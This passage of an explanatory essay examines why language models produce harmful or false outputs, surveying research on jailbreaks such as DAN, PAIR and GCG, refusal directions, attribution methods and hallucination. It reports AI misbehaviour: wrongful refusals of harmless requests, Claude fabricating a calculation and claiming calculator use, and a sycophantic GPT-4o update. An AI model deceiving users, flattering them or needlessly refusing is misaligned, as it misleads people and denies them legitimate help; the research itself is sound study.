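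Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the analysis into the response. They averaged the internal state over the first 32 tokens of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The difference between harmful and harmless replies gave them a harmfulness direction for the response, and the difference between refusals and harmful replies gave them a refusal direction. They then measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of three types, known as DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack:

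| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

DAN fits the second diagnosis, because the model registered the harm but the refusal didn't follow. CodeAttack fits the first. PAIR fits neither diagnosis well, since the model complied even though the refusal signal was present before the first token. A signal measured in one layer is evidence about whether a model will refuse, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

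The last column means that a model can fail to register the harm in the prompt but still register it during the reply. With PAIR, the harmfulness signal appeared after the model had started writing harmful text. Chua and colleagues think the refusal signal also came too late to change the reply. Their measurements fit this account, but don't by themselves show that the reply stayed harmful because the signal was late.

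The choice of layer also matters. In layer 12 of the Llama model, the harmfulness and refusal directions largely overlapped, so an investigator who looked only there could not have told the two diagnoses apart. In layer 27, the directions were nearly perpendicular.

If the diagnoses are right, strengthening the link between the signals should help most where some signal exists. Chua and colleagues trained the models so that both signals would rise together on harmful requests. In Llama, PAIR's success rate fell from 47 to 6 percent, while CodeAttack's fell only from 35 to 29 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples cut PAIR's success rate to about 5 percent, so the drop isn't evidence that the new link helped, although the pattern appears to match the prediction. The link more clearly reduced wrongful refusals. The model refused 3.5 percent of the harmless prompts in one test, compared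 with 24 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Refusing at the start and stopping midway

A single reply can require both diagnoses at different points. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines the jailbreak mentioned earlier, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to give bomb-making instructions and refused only after finishing a sentence. The model refused at once when someone asked for the same thing plainly.

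The model didn't refuse at the start because the request was disguised and the model had not yet connected it with making a bomb. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) says that Claude would comply if it recognised only that a request concerned bombs, but began to refuse when it recognised that the request was about making one.

If the question is why the model didn't stop midway, failure to recognise the topic is no longer a good explanation, because the model's own words had already made the topic plain. The researchers found that the model was under pressure to continue the sentence grammatically. That pressure can't explain why the model didn't refuse at the start, when there was no sentence to finish.

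Training on more disguised requests might fix the first problem without affecting the second. Training the model to break off mid-sentence might do the reverse. In the medicine case, a chatbot that has written "you can take up to" may likewise tend to give a number next. If so, a warning is a much less likely foil after those words than at the start.

The researchers had planned to compare this jailbreak with another disguised version of the request, which Claude refused. They expected the two to differ only slightly, which would make the cause of the difference easy to find, but the refusal turned out to have separate causes. The idea of *making* a bomb seemed to play little part in it, so they changed the disguised request to ask how to *detect* a bomb. Claude still refused and wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating explosives. When they asked the same harmless question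 plainly, Claude answered it.

Grammar also influenced the reply. After "I do not provide", the sentence needed an object that Claude would refuse to provide, and creating explosives was a plausible one. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for the word "bomb", the sentence instead ended with identifying individuals or groups, which Claude also refuses to do. They could not find out why Claude refused in the first place, because their method didn't capture the parts of the computation that supplied much of the input to its harmful-request features.

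A comparison case that ends in a refusal therefore may not help explain why another request got an answer. An investigator should first check that the refusal depended on the harm in question. A simple way to do this is to change the request to a harmless one, as the researchers did, and see whether the model still refuses.

If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the outcome can also change partway through that reasoning, so "at the start" may need to mean the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the reply.

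### The margin over time

Tracing a single reply in this way takes a lot of work. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* uses a method that takes less work and needs only the logits. It records the compliance-refusal margin before the first token and at every token of the reply. The margin is positive when the logits favour complying words and negative when they favour refusing words.

The logits of refusing words would be a poor guide by themselves, because they rise and fall with the logits of the other set from one token to the next. The margin, like any logit difference, cancels this shared movement.

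In the experiments, the two averages moved almost entirely together, with a correlation of 0.979. The researchers tested how well different scores separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the margin averaged over the reply is higher for the success about 79 percent of the time. The refusing words alone rank the pair correctly 62 percent of the time, and the average of both sets does so 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

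The main experiment covered four models (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters) and three types of jailbreak, with 60 harmful prompts for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 720 replies. Within the first five tokens, the average margins for successful and failed jailbreaks already differed by more than one standard deviation. In one pair of replies from Mistral to the same question, the margin first favoured refusal at token 5 in the failed jailbreak and at token 42 in the successful one.

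Some of the difference existed before the model had written anything. The margin at that point ranked random pairs correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the average over the first five tokens. These figures combine very different cases, and for one jailbreak of Qwen the five-token average did little better than chance.

Models with similar failure rates could also differ in how their margins changed over time. The researchers put the margins of successful jailbreaks on a scale where 0 is the average for all the harmful requests in that combination and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same format. The same type of jailbreak succeeded 55 percent of the time on Llama and 58 percent on Qwen. On Llama, the scaled margin of the successful jailbreaks went from 0.35 before the first token to 0.84 during the reply. On Qwen, it went from 0.14 to 0.31, although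 that shift was not statistically significant.

Two types of jailbreak on Gemma gave clearer shifts, with success rates of 38 and 33 percent:

| Jailbreak of Gemma | Before the first token | During the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| GCG | 0.27 | 0.79 |

This suggests that DeepInception acts mostly before the reply and GCG mostly during it. Converting the figures back into logits makes the difference much smaller. Before the first token, successful replies exceeded the average by about 1.5 for DeepInception and 1.1 for GCG, and during the reply by about 0.3 for both. Most of the contrast in the table therefore comes from the harmless requests that set the top of the scale. When the researchers used one scale for all of Gemma's results, both jailbreaks showed a larger shift during the reply than before it. A diagnosis based on timing can thus depend on a second, easily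 overlooked comparison with harmless requests.

The researchers also compared the margin with a direction in the models' internal states. The two were related as expected in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the relationship was strong only on Llama. On Qwen, it was reversed for two of the three jailbreaks. The researchers also derived the direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it may have mixed harmfulness with refusal, which Zhao and colleagues had taken care to separate.

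The margin alone can't distinguish the two diagnoses. If it favours compliance from the first token onwards, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it without refusing. An investigator with access to the internal state can also measure the harmfulness signal. Outsiders often can't use even the margin, because it requires the scores of specific words, and an interface that shows only the 20 most likely tokens omits nearly all scores.

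### Which refusal?

All these measurements depend on what counts as a refusal. The "I can't" score from *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* was an imperfect guide to which prompts the model refused, and it was very low even when the model refused. It can help rank prompts, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a refusal.

Refusals also differ in the reasons they give. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted them into four groups, which in the medicine case might look like this:

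| Stated reason | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." |
| Lack of ability | "I don't have reliable information about this combination." |
| Policy | "My guidelines only allow me to give doses to medical staff." |
| Ethics or harm | "Giving you a number could put your life at risk." |

The nursing remark explains why the chatbot didn't give the policy refusal, since the user had met its condition. It doesn't explain why the chatbot didn't say that it lacked reliable information, which would have been true whoever was asking. For that foil, the investigator has to find out why the chatbot answered despite the gap in its knowledge, perhaps by looking for something like the circuit that makes Claude decline questions about unknown names.

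The reason a model gives for refusing is not always the real cause, as Claude's mistaken remark about creating explosives shows, but it helps specify the foil. The most common kind of refusal may not be the relevant one. When Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, most of the models mainly cited ethics or harm in their refusals. An investigator who uses a typical refusal as the foil may therefore ask why the chatbot didn't condemn the request, even though condemnation would be an odd reply to a woman with back pain.

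Li and colleagues classified replies by what they did, because a model can announce a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. A score based on the opening words would count such a reply as a refusal. In about 2 percent of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the model's interface returned an error. If a chatbot's earlier "refusal" was really such a block, the investigator should look at the filter, because the model's internal workings won't explain why it later answered.

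### How training shapes refusal

The parts of a model responsible for refusal also depend on how the developer trained it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each. One method had the model imitate good replies. Another added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third used pairs of better and worse replies. They then used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts affected refusal.

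In Llama, the largest effect after imitation training came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from a late MLP layer that promoted refusal. After training on pairs, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods.

On one set of jailbreak tests, Llama gave harmful answers 34 percent of the time after imitation training, 7 percent after training with reasoning and 1 percent after training on pairs. The three versions also refused 60, 43 and 34 percent of harmless prompts, respectively. These differences may not come from the method alone, because training on pairs required a different set of examples.

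A finding about one version's refusal may therefore not apply to the next version, even if the developer built both on the same base model. An attention head that explains why one version didn't refuse may matter much less in another.

Models seem to represent harm before they learn to refuse. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* studied successive stages of one model's training. It found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, could modestly steer the finished model. Directions from later stages steered it much more effectively. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a similar account of Claude, in which fine-tuning combined many separate representations of harmful subjects into a general representation of harmful requests.

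A model can therefore represent the subject of a request without treating it as a reason to refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* found signs of this in Llama-3.2-3B, which refused only about 63 percent of harmful prompts. The researchers fitted a simple formula to predict refusal from 75 internal features. Many of the features with the most weight were active on harmful content but predicted *compliance*, including one for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The formula was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, so it is weak evidence about any one feature. But it suggests another possibility to check before blaming a missing refusal on a failure to recognise the subject. The model may have represented the subject accurately, but its training may never have connected that subject with refusing.

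## When the foil is a correct answer or a different wrong one

With "two" or "twelve" as the foil, the question changes from why the chatbot gave the woman a number to why it gave eight. The main studies of such questions cover grammar, mathematics, code and general knowledge rather than harm. Their methods are easier to apply to harmful outputs than their findings are.

### Which words in the prompt favoured the output

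*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied contrastive explanations, then new to language models, to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". An ordinary attribution gave most of the credit to the last word, "from". That explains why a verb ending in "-ing" came next, but not why it was "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the foil, the credit went to "dog", and with "walking" it went to "stop", which suggests that something unpleasant will follow.

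Yin and Neubig adapted three existing ways of scoring the words in a prompt. D is the model's score for the fact minus its score for the foil.

- Gradient norm measures how much D would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. It adds up the sizes of these responses and ignores their signs, so it can't tell whether the word favoured the fact or the foil.
- Gradient times input multiplies each response by the number it belongs to before adding them up. A positive total favours the fact and a negative one favours the foil.
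- Erasure blanks out the word, runs the model again and subtracts the new D from the old one.

If D were 3 with the full prompt and 0.5 with "dog" blanked out, for example, erasure would give "dog" a score of 2.5. Erasure directly measures the effect of removing a word, but it needs a separate run for every word. The gradient methods approximate that effect with much less compute on long prompts.

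To check the scores, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Only "Katherine" shows which is right, so a good explanation should give that word a high score. The contrastive methods generally did this better than the plain ones, which didn't always beat random scores. Their advantage usually grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. That is encouraging for long conversations, where a remark like the woman's mention of nursing may come many sentences before the harmful words.

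They also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what GPT-2 would do. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 judgements about which of two words the model had favoured. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half of the examples.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy overall | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input, no foil | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
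| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Naming the foil raised overall accuracy by about one and a half points with either method, a small gain that Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. In the last column, which matters most to someone diagnosing failures, people given contrastive explanations still did barely better than chance.

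Their most useful result for choosing foils came from another experiment, in which they grouped foils whose explanations looked alike. For a given output word, they used the 10,000 most common words in the vocabulary as foils, across 500 sentences. When the output was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "black", one group consisted mostly of colours, and another contained words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "Italian". So the parts of a sentence that explain why GPT-2 wrote "black" rather than "red" may not explain why it wrote "black" rather than "Asian".

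Foils from the same group can replace one another. If the same words in the prompt lead the model to choose "eight" over both "ten" and "twelve", a report on the medicine case needs only one of those comparisons, plus a separate one for "two".

The method also explained some real mistakes. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name in the text, or names and pronouns of the opposite gender, had often influenced the choice.

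### Finding the first wrong token in real failures

Tan and colleagues applied the same idea to Qwen3 models' failures on standard benchmarks. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The failures were of ability, such as not following instructions or getting sums wrong, rather than harmful outputs. The study is therefore a good guide to how an investigator might proceed, but weak evidence about why a large chatbot gives dangerous advice.

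There were four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "do not use any commas". GAIA2 gives an agent tasks in simulated apps, with prompts that average more than 12,000 tokens. MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains programming tasks.

Tan and colleagues used the first wrong token as the fact and had four other language models propose which token that was. On three of the benchmarks, at least two of the four models picked the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases, and picked tokens within three positions of each other in 87 to 89 percent. Human annotators approved 86 to 97 percent of the matches under this looser three-token criterion.

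Moving back just three tokens can change the foil, though. In "You can take up to eight a day", the word three places before "eight" is "take". An alternative at that point might begin "You can ask your pharmacist", which leads to a warning rather than a safer number.

As the foil, the researchers took the first of the failing model's ten highest-ranked tokens at that position that would lead to a better continuation. If none would, they tried the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. The foil then had to pass the recovery test.

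The test rules out foils that only look right. Suppose an investigator replaces "eight" with "two" in the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot continues with "a day", the foil passes. If it continues with "every three hours", the woman could still take 16 tablets in a day, so the foil fails. Studying the preference for "eight" over "two" would then be a poor way to find the source of the danger, because the chatbot gives a dangerous dose with either word.

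Most failures had no foil that passed:

| Benchmark | Failures | No clear first wrong token | No suitable foil | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |

Most of the remaining failures were excluded because the reply never ended or the preference was too weak to trust. Based on the last column, about 200 of the 926 failures were usable, though the published percentages don't add up exactly. For code, the most common obstacle was that the researchers couldn't identify a single token where the program went wrong, so they couldn't go on to choose a foil.

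Requiring a logit difference above 1, to exclude weak preferences, removed 13.3 percent of the mathematics failures. Tan and colleagues had each model always produce its most likely token. In a chatbot that samples its tokens, chance would be a large part of the explanation for any choice with a logit difference this small.

### Tracing the preference back to the prompt

Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the usable cases. The method divides the logit difference at the end of the model among the internal states in the last layer, then divides each state's share among the states that fed into it, and so on back to the words of the prompt. A positive share favours the wrong token, and a negative share favours the foil. If the difference were 2, the words already written might account for 3 and the user's instruction for −1.

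In practice, the software multiplies each state by a gradient, using special rules for the steps that aren't simple sums. The method is therefore closely related to Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient times input. The shares are approximate and may not add up exactly to the logit difference.

An *attribution graph* shows the route between a word in the prompt and the output, which the scores for the prompt's words leave out. Each point in the graph is an internal state at one layer and one position in the text, and each link shows how much of the difference passed between two states. A full graph would be unreadable, so the researchers dropped points with a relevance below 0.01 and kept only enough of the strongest links to carry 85 percent of the total between each pair of layers.

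On every benchmark except MATH, the word scores alone explained most of the usable failures. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to words that should have determined its output. In one IFEval case, a user wanted a Japanese travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, as it did in a model about seven times the size, but it didn't.

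In some failures, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant word. In one task, it had to write a program that lists the even digits between two numbers, a and b. The examples showed that a could be the larger number, so the program should have started counting from the smaller one, but the model started from a. Much of the support for that choice came from the mention of "a" as the first input, which had no bearing on where to start.

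In another case, the word scores explained little. A user told the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two names in double angular brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First" instead, with a logit difference of 5.25, or odds of about 190 to 1. The words about brackets supported the right token. According to the graph, support for the brackets became stronger than support for "First" in layer 16 of the model's 28 layers, but "First" gained more in the later layers and ended with the higher logit.

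The instruction about brackets therefore did influence the model, but something else outweighed it. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives a similar account of models that close the wrong number of parentheses when writing code. It looked for the parts of each model that favoured the correct closing token over the other closing tokens, and attributes the errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. For such a failure, making the instruction more prominent may help less than weakening whatever competes with it.

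Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the smallest model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.41, but it wrote "1.4" and then "0" rather than "1". No word in the prompt favoured "0", so tracing preferences back to words reveals little. Tan and colleagues think that such errors require analysing individual neurons. In another failure, nearly all of the preference came from the marker at the start of the text and other built-in biases, and very little came from the model's written reasoning.

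### How far to trust these diagnoses

The recovery test may partly explain why overlooked words were so common. It keeps only failures in which the model could continue correctly after a single change. In most of these the model had the necessary ability, so the test tends to exclude failures caused by a lack of ability. The medicine case could easily be one of those, since the training text had almost nothing on the combination. The study therefore doesn't show that most wrong answers come from overlooking something in the prompt.

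Interpreting the scores also takes judgement, and two people reading the same scores could easily reach different diagnoses. Two researchers sorted the explained failures by whether the model had underweighted relevant words, overweighted irrelevant ones, or both. At first they agreed on only 39 percent of the IFEval cases and 58 percent of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83 percent of a set of 24 EvalPlus cases.

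As a more objective check, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This worked every time and took an average of 1.7 masked tokens. With scores from an ordinary gradient method, it worked in 96.7 percent of cases and took an average of 3.7.

This is good evidence that the highlighted words contributed to the error, but weaker evidence about the contrast, because the test counts any move away from the wrong token as a success. In the medicine case, masking a word might change "eight" to "twelve". To confirm an explanation of why the chatbot said "eight" rather than "two", the investigator should check that masking makes "two" the first choice.

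Written reasoning can also change which tokens are compared. For three of the benchmarks, the researchers switched off the reasoning that the models write before answering. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval failures, they put 16 in the same category as before. Four of the others now had a different first wrong token and foil, and in the fifth the model never stopped writing.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether their explanations depended on which foil they picked. For each of 12 failures, they chose three more foils and repeated the analysis. On average, 7.51 of the ten words that most strongly favoured the error were the same as before.

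That is only partly reassuring, because there were just twelve cases and the new foils were other plausible alternatives to the same error. Given Yin and Neubig's groups, we would expect such foils to need similar evidence. Some of the overlap is also probably built into the method, because a word that raises the wrong token's logit increases the difference whatever the foil is. In the invented table of logits, the limit the woman quoted favoured "eight" over all three foils. The result therefore supports replacing one correct answer with another as the foil, but not with a refusal.

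### Replacing a step instead of a token

When changing a single token can't correct an answer, an investigator can try replacing a larger piece. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies the recovery test to whole steps of reasoning. It defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step that could be replaced with another of similar size so that the model goes on to succeed. Without the size limit, a new first step could contain the whole solution.

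Testing every step is slow, so the method first compares a failed attempt with a successful one. For mathematics and coding, Qwen3-8B tried the same problem up to eight times, until it had produced one success and one failure. An AI model then split both attempts into small steps and worked out which steps depended on which. The method works backwards from the correct final answer to the nearest step that both attempts share. It treats the later steps that appear only in the failed attempt as possible causes of the failure, then replaces each one in turn and has the model finish the problem again.

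This method found a step whose replacement led to success in 76.9 percent of failures on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 64.6 percent on the harder MATH500. On two sets of programming tasks, the figures were 53.4 and 23.0 percent. Two earlier methods did worse on all four sets.

These figures may include some luck. Zhu and colleagues used only problems the model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so it might sometimes have succeeded on a second try without any change to the suspected step. An investigator can check by rerunning the model from the same point with the original step left in. If it recovers nearly as often, the step wasn't the cause. The selection also leaves out problems the model always gets wrong, which again excludes most failures caused by missing knowledge.

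For a harmful answer, the investigator also has to decide what counts as recovery. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, but the chatbot could have given the safe dose or told the woman to ask a pharmacist, and either would have been acceptable. Suppose the chatbot had written out its reasoning and one step read "the usual limit is eight a day". Replacing that step with "check whether the sleeping tablets change the limit" might lead to a warning but never to the safe dose, "two". The original step would then explain why the chatbot didn't give a warning, but not why it didn't give the safe dose.

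### False answers and missing knowledge

The natural foils for a false statement include an admission that the model doesn't know and the true answer. Anthropic's researchers studied a case in which these two seem to have different causes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a colleague of theirs, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

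The difference seems to come from the circuit that made Claude decline the question about "Michael Batkin". Several of the known-name features that suppress this circuit were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper. So Claude seems to have given a false answer rather than saying "I don't know" because the name was familiar, even though it knew of no paper by Karpathy.

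Familiarity doesn't explain why Claude failed to name a paper that Karpathy did write, since a model should, if anything, have more correct information about a familiar person. The obvious explanation is that Claude had not learned which papers were his. But the researchers were investigating why Claude didn't decline to answer, and their experiment didn't test whether it had the right answer stored.

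More recent studies suggest that investigators shouldn't assume a model answered wrongly because it lacked the knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes "confabulation", which can occur when a model never learned a fact or learned it poorly, from "semantic illusion", in which a model answers wrongly although it can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

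In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong answers come from missing knowledge. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it continue. To check whether the model could retrieve the fact, they asked ordinary questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played its first show, and which band played its first show at that club.

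GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to retrieve 26 to 34 percent. With reasoning, they still failed to retrieve 11 to 12 percent. For GPT-5.2, failures to retrieve a stored fact made up more than 70 percent of all errors. Much smaller models often had not stored the facts at all, and the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, lacked 85 percent of them.

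Rare facts were harder to retrieve, too. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it could retrieve 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. A fact's obscurity therefore doesn't show that a model never learned it. But the chatbot had almost no text on the two medicines, and even an obscure Wikipedia page is probably a better source than that.

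A model can also retrieve each relevant fact and still choose the wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions about scientists, each with a correct candidate and a tempting wrong one. Separate questions tested whether the model knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. In one setting, Claude answered both of these questions correctly for about 76 percent of the items but chose the wrong scientist in 19 percent of those. These cases made up about 61 percent of its errors, while cases where it knew neither fact made up at most 5.5 percent.

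The way a user sets up a question can lead a model to answer wrongly even when it holds the right answer. *HACK* (2025) tried to cause such errors with prompts such as a story about two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a general knowledge test. A harmless-looking detail in a user's message might likewise make a model less accurate, so the investigator should also ask the question without it.

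"Why did the model say this rather than the true answer?" therefore has at least three possible explanations:

| Possible cause | What an investigator might find | A repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | It can't complete a passage that leads up to the fact, or pick the answer from a list | Add the fact to the training text, or let the model look it up |
| The model learned the fact but can't retrieve it | It completes the passage but fails on a direct question | Have the model reason before it answers |
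| The model retrieves the fact but something outweighs it | It answers a direct question correctly but makes the error in the full conversation | Find and weaken what favours the false answer |

Having a model reason before it answers is a reasonable way to test whether it has stored the correct answer, and may also fix the error. In models designed to reason this way, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't retrieve directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of those it didn't seem to have stored. Multiple choice is a less conclusive test, because a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

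In the medicine case, the investigator could inspect the training text, but an outsider would have to run these tests. The outsider could also check whether the chatbot had a circuit like Claude's. The names of both medicines are probably familiar to the chatbot, and if that familiarity suppressed the circuit, it would help explain why the chatbot didn't say it lacked reliable information about the pair. Correcting this would make the chatbot admit that it didn't know, but it wouldn't supply the safe dose.

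### A different harmful answer

We can also ask why Claude's false citation named that paper rather than another paper Karpathy didn't write. Anthropic's researchers suggest that it was a plausible guess, because Karpathy is known for work on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in the field. This explains why Claude gave that wrong answer rather than another, but not why it invented a citation at all.

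Another of their experiments separates the two questions more clearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to solve a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. The user claimed to have worked through the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards from the user's answer and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

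The user's figure therefore explains why Claude wrote 0.8 rather than some other unsupported number. The researchers couldn't find out why Claude relied on that figure, because their method doesn't trace how the model comes to attend to one part of a prompt rather than another. Removing the figure changed where the number came from, but Claude still made one up and claimed to have used a calculator.

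A different harmful answer is the right foil when someone has a particular reason to ask about a detail. Suppose a chatbot falsely says a local councillor took bribes. The councillor will want to know why it named her rather than one of her colleagues. It may have done so because she reported the bribery, so her name appears beside that word in dozens of news articles. The developer could then correct what the chatbot says about her. But if the chatbot tends to name a culprit whenever someone asks about a scandal, it may accuse one of her colleagues next.

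Simple arithmetic shows why this kind of foil can't reveal the cause of the harm. Suppose the medicine chatbot says "eight" 60 percent of the time, "twelve" 20 percent of the time, and something safe otherwise. Two repairs have these effects:

| | "Eight" | "Twelve" | Any dangerous dose | Logit difference, "eight" minus "twelve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Better detection of risky questions | 6% | 2% | 8% | 1.1 |
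| Packet limit removed from the training text | 20% | 60% | 80% | −1.1 |

Better detection prevents nine out of ten dangerous answers but doesn't affect the difference between "eight" and "twelve". Removing the packet limit reverses that difference but doesn't prevent any dangerous answers. We should expect this on Hitchcock's account, because the question already assumes that the chatbot gave one of the two dangerous doses.

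Sometimes, however, the detail is part of the harm. If a chatbot writes insults on request but does so far more readily about one ethnic group than about others, the difference is a form of discrimination, which adds to the harm of the insults. A foil in which the chatbot insults a different group can help to find the cause of that difference. An investigator who used only a refusal as the foil might miss it. If a developer then made the chatbot refuse more often, this could reduce the insults against every group but leave the same group as the main target.

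## When the comparison is another version, prompt or occasion

The medicine chatbot never refused the woman's question or told her "two" or "twelve", but last month's version did decline the same question. A comparison case can also be a similar prompt, or another run of the same prompt in which nothing went wrong.

Miller distinguishes the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is imagined, from "Why P but Q?", where Q also happened, in another situation. Miller credits the distinction to the philosopher Ylikoski, who calls the second event a *surrogate* for a claim about how the first case could have gone, much as Jones stood in for a healthy Smith.

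Lipton argues that asking about the first case directly is too vague, because it leaves open what would have been different beforehand if the chatbot had not said "eight". Perhaps the woman wouldn't have mentioned nursing, or perhaps the developer would have found better training text. A real comparison case settles much of this by specifying what happened instead and holding fixed everything the two cases have in common. Lipton adds that this includes similarities nobody knows about. If last month's version had the same gap in its training text, the gap can't be why this version answered when the old one declined, and the comparison rules it out even if the investigator has never heard of it.

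Comparing two cases can't reveal a cause they share, so an investigator who compares only these two versions will never find the gap that made the number wrong.

### Finding the difference that mattered

The method has four steps:

1. Find the nearest case in which the harm did not occur.
2. List everything that differs between the two cases.
3. Restore the differences one at a time.
4. Repeat each test often enough to compare rates.

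The comparison most similar to the harmful run is usually another run of the same prompt on the same model, where only the random draws differ. If only some runs produce the harm, the investigator is explaining how often it occurs rather than a single event. The next most similar is a run with one sentence removed from the prompt. A run on a different version of the model is usually much less similar.

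The fourth step matters because a harmful output can fail to appear by chance. If it occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For a failure that occurs 10 percent of the time, there is about a 35 percent chance of ten harmless runs in a row even if the supposed repair did nothing. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes 29 runs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, it takes about 30,000, so an investigator with access to the logits would do better to compare the probability of the harmful reply before and after the repair directly.

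Several differences at once are the main hazard. Suppose the chatbot's update changed both its standing instructions and its safety training, and the developer tests every combination on the woman's question (the figures are invented):

| Version | Gives a dangerous dose |
|---|---|
| Last month's version | 2% |
| With the new instructions only | 4% |
| With the new safety training only | 5% |
| With both | 79% |

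An investigator who adds each change separately to the old version will conclude that neither does much, while one who removes each change separately from the new version will conclude that each is responsible for nearly all of the increase. Both have measured correctly, because the new instructions add 2 percentage points if they come first and 74 if they come second. There is therefore no single answer to how much of the increase the instructions caused. Averaging over the two orders gives 38 points for the instructions and 39 for the training, which add up to the total of 77, but nobody could make a change that has either effect.

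Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, because two changes give four versions and ten give 1,024. Adding each change alone to the old version, and removing each alone from the new one, needs fewer versions. For ten changes it takes 20, plus the old and new versions themselves. If a change makes no difference in one of these tests but is decisive in the other, it probably interacts with another change.

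### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The comparison case was the previous version, which OpenAI restored. In an account published that May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they might have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because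 people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

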